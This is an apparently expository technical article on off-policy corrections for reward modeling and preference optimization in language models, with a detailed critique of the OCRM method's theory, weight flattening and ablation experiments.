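# Importance-weighted and doubly robust corrections for reward modeling and preference optimization

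## Preference data, reward models and the mismatch between data and policy

Importance weighting and doubly robust estimation are statistical methods for evaluating one policy with data collected under another. Researchers who tune language models use them because of this mismatch in preference data. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a developer trains a model to write more of the kind they preferred. But the responses often come from another model, or from an older version of the one being trained, so the comparisons may mostly cover text that the trained model seldom writes.

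Importance weighting gives a comparison more weight when the model being trained is more likely than the original source to produce its two responses, and less weight when it is less likely. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such weights to refit the reward model. A doubly robust estimator combines the weights with predictions from a model of people's preferences, and in large samples it is accurate if either the weights or the preference model is correct. Researchers used both methods in recommender systems before applying them to language models.

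### From a comparison to a trained model

A language model gives every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability, $\pi(y \mid x)$. Seen this way, it is a *policy*.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual way of collecting preferences. A developer takes a model already fine-tuned on good example answers, samples two responses from it, and shows both to a person, who picks one. The resulting preference pair consists of the prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. It doesn't include how much better the chosen response was.

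To get from choices to scores, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model. It posits a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$ for each response and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

People split evenly between two responses with equal scores and choose the higher-scoring one about 73 percent of the time when the scores differ by 1. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these percentages, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

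A reward model $r_\phi$ is a trained stand-in for the hidden score, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. The developer fits it by minimizing a logistic loss over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The loss is small when the reward model scores chosen responses well above rejected ones, and it grows quickly as the model scores rejected responses further above chosen ones.

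Next comes the policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The first term favors responses with high scores. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, increases as the policy moves away from a fixed model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

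Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the KL-penalized objective has a known best policy, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalizing constant that nobody can compute in practice, since it sums over all possible responses. It depends only on the prompt, though, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences of scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

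$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\pi(x,y_w) - h_\pi(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad h_\pi(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Minimizing it raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, measured against where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ had them. (Rafailov and colleagues say that the DPO update contains an "importance weight" for each example. They mean a factor that grows when the policy orders a pair wrongly. It has nothing to do with where the responses came from, and it is not the importance weight of the statistical literature.)

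### Three policies in one formula

The *behavior policy*, $\mu$, is the model or mixture of models that produced the responses in the dataset. The *target policy*, $\pi$, is the model in training, or the one under evaluation. The *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the anchor in the KL penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, write the DPO loss for unlimited data in a form where all three are visible. With $p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)$ for the true probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, it is

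$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y,y'\sim\mu}\left[p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The behavior policy $\mu$ determines which pairs enter the average, and how often. Training changes the target policy, which is compared with the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ inside the logarithm. The algebra does not require $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to be the same model.

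Several papers conflate the policy that generated the responses with the reference policy that anchors the penalty. In their outline of DPO, Rafailov and colleagues sample the response pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the behavior policy its own symbol, $\mu$, but in the next sentence call the source of the responses "the reference policy". In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use one symbol for both policies, though they note that the responses may come from a different model or a mix of models.

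Merging the two roles is harmless in the original laboratory setting, where a developer samples pairs from a fine-tuned model and keeps that same model as the anchor. Current practice is different. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes preference data for its reasoning models in which every chosen response comes from Qwen3 32B and every rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. The Olmo model being trained generated neither. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) notes that the preference data for Tülu 3, another open model, come from a large pool of models, which makes the behavior policy a mixture.

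When the data come from elsewhere, writing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for both the reference policy and the source of the data hides the size of the mismatch between data and policy. The target policy usually starts as a copy of the reference policy, so this notation implies that the data distribution and the policy are identical at the start of training and diverge only as training proceeds. If the responses come from Qwen and the policy is an Olmo model, the two differ before the first update.

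Rafailov and colleagues explain that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. That holds if the reward model was trained on responses sampled from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the responses came from some other model, staying close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ may keep the policy in a region where the reward model had almost no training data.

As a partial remedy for data of unknown origin, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use it as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This brings $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ closer to the data, but the chosen responses are a skewed sample of what the behavior policy $\mu$ generates. A response that wins 90 percent of its comparisons appears among the chosen ones 1.8 times as often as $\mu$ generates it. Importance weights require the *propensity* of a response, meaning the probability $\mu(y \mid x)$ that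 the behavior policy produces it, which the fine-tuned model therefore does not estimate.

### The importance-weighting identity

Suppose $f(y)$ is any quantity that depends on a response, such as its score or the loss on it. The goal is its average under $\pi$, and the available samples come from $\mu$. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu(y)$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y) f(y) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y)\right].$$

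The ratio $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ is the importance weight. The identity is exact, provided that $\mu$ gives some probability to every response that $\pi$ can produce.

Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B, and made-up numbers:

| Response | Behavior policy $\mu$ | Target policy $\pi$ | Weight $\pi/\mu$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 5 |

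The true average under $\pi$ is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 5 = 3.8$. A plain average over the data converges to $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 5 = 1.8$, less than half the true value. The weighted average converges to $0.8 \times 0.375 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3.5 \times 5 = 0.3 + 3.5 = 3.8$.

The weighted average is correct in the long run, but it can be far off in a small sample. On average, two of every ten responses are B, and a sample with two Bs gives a weighted average of exactly 3.8. With only one B it drops to about 2.1, and with three it jumps to 5.5, because each B carries so much weight. The plain average would vary less over the same samples, from 1.4 to 2.2, but it is centered on the wrong number.

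For preference data the unit is a pair. Ackermann and colleagues write out the probability of a complete record, under the target policy and under the behavior policy, and divide:

$$w = \frac{P(x)\,\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{P(x)\,\mu(y_w\mid x)\,\mu(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\mu(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\mu(y_l\mid x)}.$$

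The weight of a pair is the product of the weights of its two responses. In the example, a comparison of A with B gets a weight of $0.375 \times 3.5 \approx 1.3$. Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models satisfy the coverage condition automatically, because their output layer never assigns a probability of exactly zero. This is true but offers little practical reassurance, since a positive probability can still be so small that the response will never appear in any dataset.

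### When the mismatch matters

A reward model fitted on responses from another source can often still be right for the target policy. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show why by splitting the Bradley–Terry loss into a constant and an average KL divergence between the true preference probability and the fitted one. The average is over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the dataset. The divergence is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise.

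If some setting of the model's parameters makes the divergence zero for every pair, that setting minimizes the average divergence whatever the proportions of the pairs. Reweighting the pairs changes only these proportions, so the minimizer stays the same. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives the same argument for any likelihood-based fit, where the true parameters are optimal at each input and therefore under every distribution of inputs.

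Pukdee and colleagues' guarantee extends only to pairs that the data cover. Weights cannot help with comparisons that never occur, because there is no record to weight.

When the model can represent the truth and the data cover the responses, importance weighting has no benefit in large samples and adds variance. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied covariate shift, where the inputs follow one distribution in the data and another where the model will be used, while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For a correctly specified model, uniform weights are asymptotically optimal. For a misspecified model, which cannot match the truth however much data it gets, the optimal weight is the importance weight, the ratio of the two input densities. At moderate sample sizes, the best choice lies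 between uniform weights and full importance weights.

Shimodaira compared weighted likelihood estimators only with one another. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that, under correct specification and some regularity conditions, no estimator of any kind beats the unweighted fit by more than a constant factor, even if the density ratios are unbounded. It also finds that, under misspecification, the weighted fit is optimal in certain worst cases if the ratios are bounded.

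When the model is misspecified, it cannot fit the true preferences exactly, and the mix of comparisons in the data determines where the errors fall. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example with three responses whose true scores are 1, 2 and 0, so the second is best. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. With this policy, DPO can only express scores of the form $(\alpha, -\alpha, 0)$, and no value of $\alpha$ reproduces the true ones. Gopalan and colleagues show that if comparisons of the first and third responses far outnumber the rest, DPO ranks the first response above the second, even with unlimited and noise-free data.

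Suppose the behavior policy $\mu$ produces the three responses with probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, so it rarely produces the second, which is the best. Suppose also that the reference policy is uniform and the target policy starts there. About 92 percent of the comparisons between different responses are then between the first and the third. The DPO loss has its minimum near $\alpha = 0.69$, where the fitted model gives the first response an 80 percent chance of beating the second, although the true probability is 27 percent.

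Weighting the pairs toward the uniform target policy gives comparisons that involve the second response a weight of about 11 and the others about 0.46, which moves the minimum to $\alpha \approx -0.43$. The fitted chance falls to 30 percent, and the best response ranks first. However, the weighted fit now wrongly ranks the third response above the first. Weighting moves a misspecified model's errors to pairs that the target policy seldom produces, but it cannot make the model correct.

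Whether importance weights help therefore depends on whether real reward models and policies are misspecified. Ackermann and colleagues assume that they are, and use this assumption to explain overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while people's opinion of the responses stops improving or gets worse. Ge and colleagues argue that large models in machine learning generally are so expressive that treating them as well specified is approximately right. They also cite work on linear models with more parameters than data points, in which reweighted training reaches the same solution as unweighted training once the model fits every training example perfectly. If reward models behaved the same way, weighting would have no effect.

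Using a larger model removes only part of the error in preference learning. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, separate the error that comes from a model being too small from the error that comes from the Bradley–Terry form itself. Adding parameters removes the first error but not the second, because Bradley–Terry requires score differences to sum to zero around any three responses, a constraint that people's preferences need not satisfy. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reports that votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, contain cyclic patterns beyond sampling noise that no single score can represent. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) analyzes the DPO loss and reaches a related conclusion that, without the Bradley–Terry assumption, the policy DPO converges to depends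 on the distributions of chosen and rejected responses in the dataset.

Some misspecification is therefore almost certain, but how much harm it does is less clear. *Olmo 3* trained on preference pairs that came entirely from other models, without importance weights. Its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model still improved from 57.6 to 62.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 67.8 to 75.1 on a coding benchmark, though it fell from 94.4 to 92.4 on an easier mathematics test. Preference training can thus work despite a mismatch between the behavior and target policies. These results don't show whether weights would have made it work better, because they include no weighted run for comparison.

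### Voters and prompts

The prompt probability $P(x)$ and the label probability $P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$ cancel in the derivation of the pair weight because the derivation assumes each is the same in the data and the target. The weights therefore do not correct for annotators whose preferences differ from those of the target population, or for prompts that differ from those users will send.

Both problems are common. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) cites OpenAI's report that roughly half of its evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old. OpenAI also selected evaluators for agreement with its researchers' judgments. Evaluators often talk to the model about whatever they like, so their conversations need not match any particular distribution of prompts.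 A developer who knew how the prompts differ could add a ratio to correct for the difference, but this separate correction would have its own data requirements. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that the Bradley–Terry fit can also be wrong, even with unlimited data, when evaluators attend more closely to some pairs than to others.

The label probability can also fail to cancel when the labels don't come from voters. In the *Olmo 3* reasoning data, the chosen response is the one the larger Qwen model wrote. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when chosen and rejected responses come independently from two sources, the Bradley–Terry score that fits the data is the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' probabilities. The "preference" in such data reflects the difference between the two generators, and no single $\mu$ produced both responses. A developer therefore can't learn what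 people would prefer among Olmo's own responses by multiplying two ratios.

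## Reweighting the reward model's training loss

The pair weight is easiest to justify when one known model wrote both responses and someone else compared them. Ackermann and colleagues use off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM) in this setting. OCRM periodically pauses reinforcement learning, weights each old comparison by how likely the current policy is to produce its two responses, and refits the reward model. This step needs no new responses or preference labels.

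### The weighted loss

Write $\ell_\phi(y,y')$ for the reward model's logistic loss on a comparison that $y$ won. Before anyone votes, the expected loss on two responses is

$$g_\phi(x,y,y') = p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\ell_\phi(y,y') + p^*(y'\succ y\mid x)\,\ell_\phi(y',y).$$

This quantity depends on the two texts, the annotators and the reward model. It doesn't depend on which policy wrote the texts, so the importance-weighting identity applies to it as to any other function of the responses:

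$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y,y'\sim\pi}\big[g_\phi(x,y,y')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi(y'\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)\,\mu(y'\mid x)}\;g_\phi(x,y,y')\right].$$

Nobody knows $p^*$, but nobody needs to. An annotator picks $y$ with probability $p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)$, so the loss on the recorded winner and loser equals $g_\phi$ on average. This is why the label probability cancels out of the weight. With $N$ recorded comparisons and their weights $w_n$, the developer minimizes

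$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\,\ell_\phi\big(y_w^{(n)},y_l^{(n)}\big).$$

### Why an unweighted reward model becomes inconsistent

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the right answer as data accumulate. Let $\phi_\mu$ be the parameters that minimize the expected loss on pairs from the behavior policy, and $\phi_\pi$ those that minimize it on pairs from the current policy. With unlimited data, the ordinary fit converges to $\phi_\mu$. But policy updates use scores for responses from $\pi$, and for those the best available parameters are $\phi_\pi$. By definition,

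$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\phi_\mu) \ge \mathcal{L}_\pi(\phi_\pi).$$

At the start of training, $\pi$ equals $\mu$, so the two sides are equal. After the first update, the two sides generally differ, and collecting more comparisons from $\mu$ doesn't remove the difference.

The error then passes to the policy. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of a response according to its *advantage*, which is how far its penalized score lies above or below the average for the prompt. Advantages computed from $\phi_\mu$ are generally wrong. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and updates.

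All of this holds only for a misspecified reward model, which the paper assumes.

The paper also bounds how much worse the ordinary fit $\hat\phi$ does than the weighted fit $\tilde\phi$. With enough data,

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\hat\phi)-\mathcal{L}_\pi(\tilde\phi) \;\le\; \big[\mathcal{L}_\pi(\hat\phi)-\mathcal{L}_\mu(\hat\phi)\big] + \big[\mathcal{L}_\mu(\phi_\pi)-\mathcal{L}_\pi(\phi_\pi)\big].$$

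Ackermann and colleagues write that both brackets are positive whenever the policies differ, and they count this as evidence for the method. This inference is weak because a gap can be zero even when its upper limit is positive. The brackets also need not both be positive. If the reward model is correctly specified, $\hat\phi$ converges to $\phi_\pi$ and the brackets cancel, however far the policy has moved. The case for weighting depends on the earlier inequality and on how badly misspecified the reward model is.

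### An error bound that grows with the largest weight

The weighted fit is consistent, and the paper bounds its error in finite samples. Suppose that no weight exceeds $W$ and no single loss exceeds $C$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\tilde\phi)-\mathcal{L}_\pi(\phi_\pi) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F}) + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

Here $\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F})$ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the reward model's score differences can fit pure noise on $N$ examples. Setting $W=1$ gives the bound for an ordinary fit with no shift. The factor $W$ enters because one comparison can change the average loss by up to $WC/N$ instead of $C/N$, and a small change in a score difference can change the loss by up to $W$ times as much.

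Both terms shrink as $N$ grows, but if $W$ doubles, keeping the second term the same size takes four times as many comparisons. With the 278,496 comparisons used in the paper's language-model experiments, the second term is about $0.005\,WC$ at 95 percent confidence. Once $W$ passes roughly 194, the bound exceeds $C$, the largest possible loss, and is useless. Raw ratios of whole responses can exceed 194 by many orders of magnitude.

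A bound can also use the average squared weight in place of the maximum weight. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the gap between a policy's learned reward and its true reward with a coefficient based on the $\chi^2$ divergence, which is the average squared weight minus one. The coefficient describes how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy moves to responses that are rare in the training data. In the earlier example with responses A and B, the largest weight is 3.5 and the average squared weight is about 2.6. The average is less sensitive than the maximum to a single extreme weight, but a few large weights can still dominate it because they are squared.

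### The training loop

In theory the developer should refit the reward model after every policy update, which would cost far too much. OCRM therefore works in rounds. Reinforcement learning within a round uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the *value network*, to predict the score a response will get and bases each update on how the actual score compares with the prediction. Starting from $\pi_1=\mu$, round $i$ goes as follows:

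1. Compute the weight of every pair from the current policy $\pi_i$ and the behavior policy $\mu$. In the first round all weights are 1.
2. Train a reward model on the original comparisons with these weights.
3. Run PPO for 100,000 sampled responses, with the KL penalty measured from $\pi_i$ instead of $\mu$. The result is $\pi_{i+1}$.
4. Reset the value network and the optimizer's running averages, which belong to the old reward model.

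Step 3 changes the reference policy at the start of each round. After reweighting, the reward model should be accurate near $\pi_i$, so the penalty now keeps the policy near $\pi_i$. This assumes that the weights did make the reward model accurate there.

But moving the anchor also affects the policy independently of the weights. If the reward model stayed the same and each round reached its optimum, every round would multiply the policy's probabilities by another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$, up to normalization. Three rounds would then give the same policy as one round with a penalty of $\beta/3$. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether plain PPO with a weaker penalty does as well as OCRM. Weakening the penalty improved on the default of $\beta=0.05$, but PPO didn't reach OCRM's score at any strength they tried, even though they tuned $\beta$ only for PPO in this comparison.

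Longer rounds, with more samples between refits, gave better final policies in the experiments, even though the theory says that more frequent refitting should be better because the reward model would lag less. Ackermann and colleagues suspect the value network is the cause. It predicts poorly for roughly the first 20,000 samples after a reset, so bad updates make up much of a short round. That is plausible, but it also means the experiments never tested the frequent correction that the theory recommends.

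The extra computation is modest. On eight A100 processors, three rounds took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO with the same number of samples. Each refit took about 10 minutes to compute the weights and 42 to train the reward model.

### Results with a gold reward model

Because human votes are expensive, the experiments use a larger *gold* reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, in place of people. The gold model labels the pairs, a smaller reward model learns from these labels, and the policy trains against the smaller model. At the end, the gold model compares the policy's responses with reference responses from the dataset. This design makes overoptimization visible because the gold model's score, which is treated as the true score, is available at every step. However, the win rates measure agreement with the gold model, not with people.

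In the experiments, the response with the higher gold-model score always wins, so the true preference probability is 0 or 1. The Bradley–Terry probability is never exactly 0 or 1 for a finite difference in scores, so the experiments satisfy the misspecification assumption by construction. Real votes are noisy and would not satisfy it in this way.

The two tasks are TL;DR, which involves summarizing Reddit posts, and a version of the AlpacaFarm chatbot dataset with prompts of at most 512 tokens and responses of at most 106. The policies come from the open model families Pythia and Qwen 2.5. The table gives win rates in percent.

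| Task and model | Fine-tuned start | PPO | RLP-SPG | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 17.8 ± 4.5 | 62.9 ± 2.7 | 57.1 ± 9.7 | 71.4 ± 2.9 | 73.6 ± 1.7 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 80.5 | 72.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 47.3 | – | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 64.9 | – | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 21.3 | 23.6 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
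| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 66.1 | 60.8 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first row averages three seeds, each with its own fine-tuned model and comparisons, and the figures after ± are standard deviations. All other rows come from single runs. The 6.9B runs replace PPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has no value network and instead compares each response with the average of several others to the same prompt.

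On summarization, OCRM consistently beats PPO, by 9 to 28 points after three rounds. It is already ahead after two rounds, with 200,000 training samples to PPO's 300,000. On AlpacaFarm the gains shrink to about 3 points, each based on a single run. DPO scored 43.7 percent on the first row, and a weighted variant of DPO scored 47.0. On AlpacaFarm with Qwen, DPO reached 67.6, above PPO and within 2 points of OCRM.

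RLP-SPG is an alternative way to keep the reward model up to date. It samples ten responses per prompt from the current policy and uses a separate language model to group those that mean the same thing. If the largest group has at least four members, it provides the "preferred" response, and another group provides the rejected one. Because the new pairs come from the current policy, this solves the distribution problem completely, but the labels reflect the policy's most frequent answers rather than anyone's preferences. Ackermann and colleagues found no public code, so they reimplemented the method from its description. It did worse than plain PPO in three of the four settings tested.

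*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) includes a similar baseline, which repeatedly retrains the reward model's output layer on labels derived from the model's own scores. This baseline beat ordinary reinforcement learning only slightly. New responses don't help much without new information about which of them are better. OCRM keeps the original labels, which is an advantage over both methods.

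Ackermann and colleagues also replaced the gold model with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, for both labeling and evaluation. To cancel the model's slight bias toward whichever summary came first, they presented each pair in both orders at evaluation and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. PPO won 57.0 percent of comparisons, while OCRM won 62.9 percent after two rounds and 70.4 percent after three. In another run with the original gold model, OCRM's win rate kept rising, to 74.4 percent in the fourth round and 74.9 percent in the fifth. The whole procedure therefore works, at least on small models and short texts.

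### How much the weights vary

Even if the procedure works, the weights may not be the reason. The language-model experiments use a compressed version of the weights from the derivation, which combines two standard techniques for reducing variance.

*Flattened* weights raise the ratio to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. At $\eta=1$ the weight is unchanged, and at $\eta=0$ every weight is 1. *Relative* weights divide by a mixture of the two distributions instead of the behavior policy's alone. If $w$ is the raw pair weight, the relative weight is

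$$\frac{w}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,w},$$

which can never exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. OCRM applies both, with $\alpha=0.9$ and $\eta=0.001$:

$$\tilde w = \left(\frac{w}{0.9+0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}.$$

The fraction is at most 10, so no weight can exceed $10^{0.001}\approx1.002$. The lower end is nearly as close to 1:

| $\log w$ | Raw weight | Relative weight | Weight used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | $1.9\times10^{-22}$ | $2.1\times10^{-22}$ | 0.951 |
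| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.000050 | 0.990 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 9.996 | 1.002 |
| 50 | $5.2\times10^{21}$ | 10 | 1.002 |

A pair that the current policy is $10^{21}$ times less likely to produce than the behavior policy still gets 95 percent of full weight. The weight falls to half at a log ratio of about −693. For two responses of 106 tokens each, this requires the tokens to be about 26 times less likely under the current policy, on a geometric average.

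An exponent of $\eta=0.001$ (with $\alpha=1$) is too small to approximate the geometric mean of the token-by-token ratios on AlpacaFarm, though the paper offers this approximation as a rule of thumb for choosing the exponent, based on a response length of 106 tokens. A geometric mean over 106 tokens needs an exponent of $1/106\approx0.0094$, more than nine times larger. At a log ratio of −50, an exponent of 0.0094 gives a weight of 0.62, while 0.001 gives 0.95. Counting the tokens of both responses lowers the required exponent to 0.0047, which is still almost five times the paper's value.

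Flattening also changes what the reward model converges to, and the consistency proof covers only raw weights. With $\eta=0.001$, the error bound looks excellent because $W$ is about 1.002, but it bounds the distance to the minimizer of a different loss, which is almost identical to the unweighted loss.

In the three-response example of a misspecified policy, raw weights of about 11 and 0.46 moved the minimum from 0.69 to −0.43. Raised to the power 0.001, these weights become 1.0024 and 0.9992, and the minimum moves by less than 0.001. Log ratios between language models are much larger than in that example, so the flattened weights can differ by several percent instead of a fraction of a percent. That is still a very slight correction for a shift that the theory treats as the main cause of overoptimization.

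Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that flattening brings back some bias, and they justify it by the lower variance. Shimodaira's finding that the best exponent at moderate sample sizes lies between 0 and 1 supports them in principle, but it doesn't imply that an exponent this close to 0 is usefully different from 0.

One experiment, on a toy problem, does use raw weights. The "responses" are points in a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units, too small to fit the surface everywhere. Refitting the reward model with the weights after every 200,000 samples made it accurate again near the current policy. Three rounds of this produced a policy close to the best possible one, while ordinary PPO stalled. In two dimensions the ratios stay manageable and the misspecification is severe, so importance weighting ought to work here. The result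 supports the theory but gives little evidence about how the method would perform on a language model with weights between 0.95 and 1.002.

### What the ablations isolate

OCRM differs from PPO in that it retrains the reward model, weights the comparisons, moves the KL anchor and resets the value network. An ablation on summarization with Pythia 1B, using one run per configuration, separates the effects of some of these changes.

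| Method | Win rate (%) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6 | −8.62 |
| PPO with resets of the value network | 60.0 | −8.41 |
| PPO with the moving KL anchor | 67.5 | −7.71 |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6 | −7.56 |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7 | −7.28 |

Moving the anchor while keeping the original reward model gains 7.9 points over PPO. Two rounds of OCRM gain 9.0 points and three rounds gain 12.1, which is 1.1 and 4.2 points more than moving the anchor alone. The standard deviation across seeds for two rounds was 2.9 points, so the 1.1-point difference could easily be noise.

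The remainder can't be attributed to the weights alone either, because no run in the paper retrains the reward model with equal weights while keeping the moving anchor and the resets. Such a run might well gain something, because by the second round the policy has learned to exploit the first reward model's particular mistakes, and a new model need not share them. Even when trained on the same comparisons, a reward model usually comes out a little different if the random initialization of its output layer or the order of the data changes. Averaging several reward models reduces overoptimization for a similar reason. Without the equal-weight run, the 1.1 or 4.2 points could come from the weights, the fresh reward model, the combination of resets with a moving anchor, or chance.

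The paper's main evidence on the weights themselves is a sweep over exponents, again with Pythia 1B and two rounds.

| $\eta$ | $\alpha$ | Weight at $\log w=-50$ | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 74.4 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 74.3 |
| 0.003 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 70.0 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.61 | 74.3 |
| 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 72.2 |
| PPO | – | – | 64.4 |

Every setting beats PPO, by between 5.6 and 10 points, which Ackermann and colleagues take as a sign that the method is robust. It is robust, but every setting also includes the moving anchor, the resets and a new reward model. As the exponent rises thirtyfold, the weights go from nearly equal to very unequal, yet the win rate shows no trend. If unequal weights caused the improvement, stronger weighting should help, at least until variance becomes a problem. Instead, the two settings closest to no weighting are among the best.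 Single runs can't rule out a small benefit or harm from unequal weighting.

The obvious missing row is $\eta=0$. Running it would require no new code, skip the 10-minute weight computation, and take about 11 hours per seed for three rounds on the same hardware.

### Experiments from 2026

Later work by some of the same researchers strengthens the case for the anchor. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) studies the moving anchor alone, with a single reward model throughout and no reweighting. It calls this method *reference resets* and identifies it with the ablation above. On TL;DR with the same gold model, resets raised the win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 percent for Pythia 1B, from 68.5 to 76.4 for Pythia 2.8B, and from 54.1 to 70.2 for Qwen 2.5 0.5B.

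The 78.1 percent is higher than the 73.6 percent that OCRM reached with three rounds on the same model and task. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the newer runs use a variant of GRPO and a tuned penalty. Still, a policy can evidently exceed OCRM's score without any correction to the reward model.

In the proposed explanation, the gradient is large just after a reset and the score climbs quickly. If training continues after the score levels off, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles where small changes to its parameters barely affect the score. The reward model's loss on the policy's current responses falls along with the gradient, because the policy moves to responses that the unchanged reward model scores more accurately. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, so for language models the evidence is the measured correlation. Lowering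 $\beta$ alone, at once or in steps, did not match the resets.

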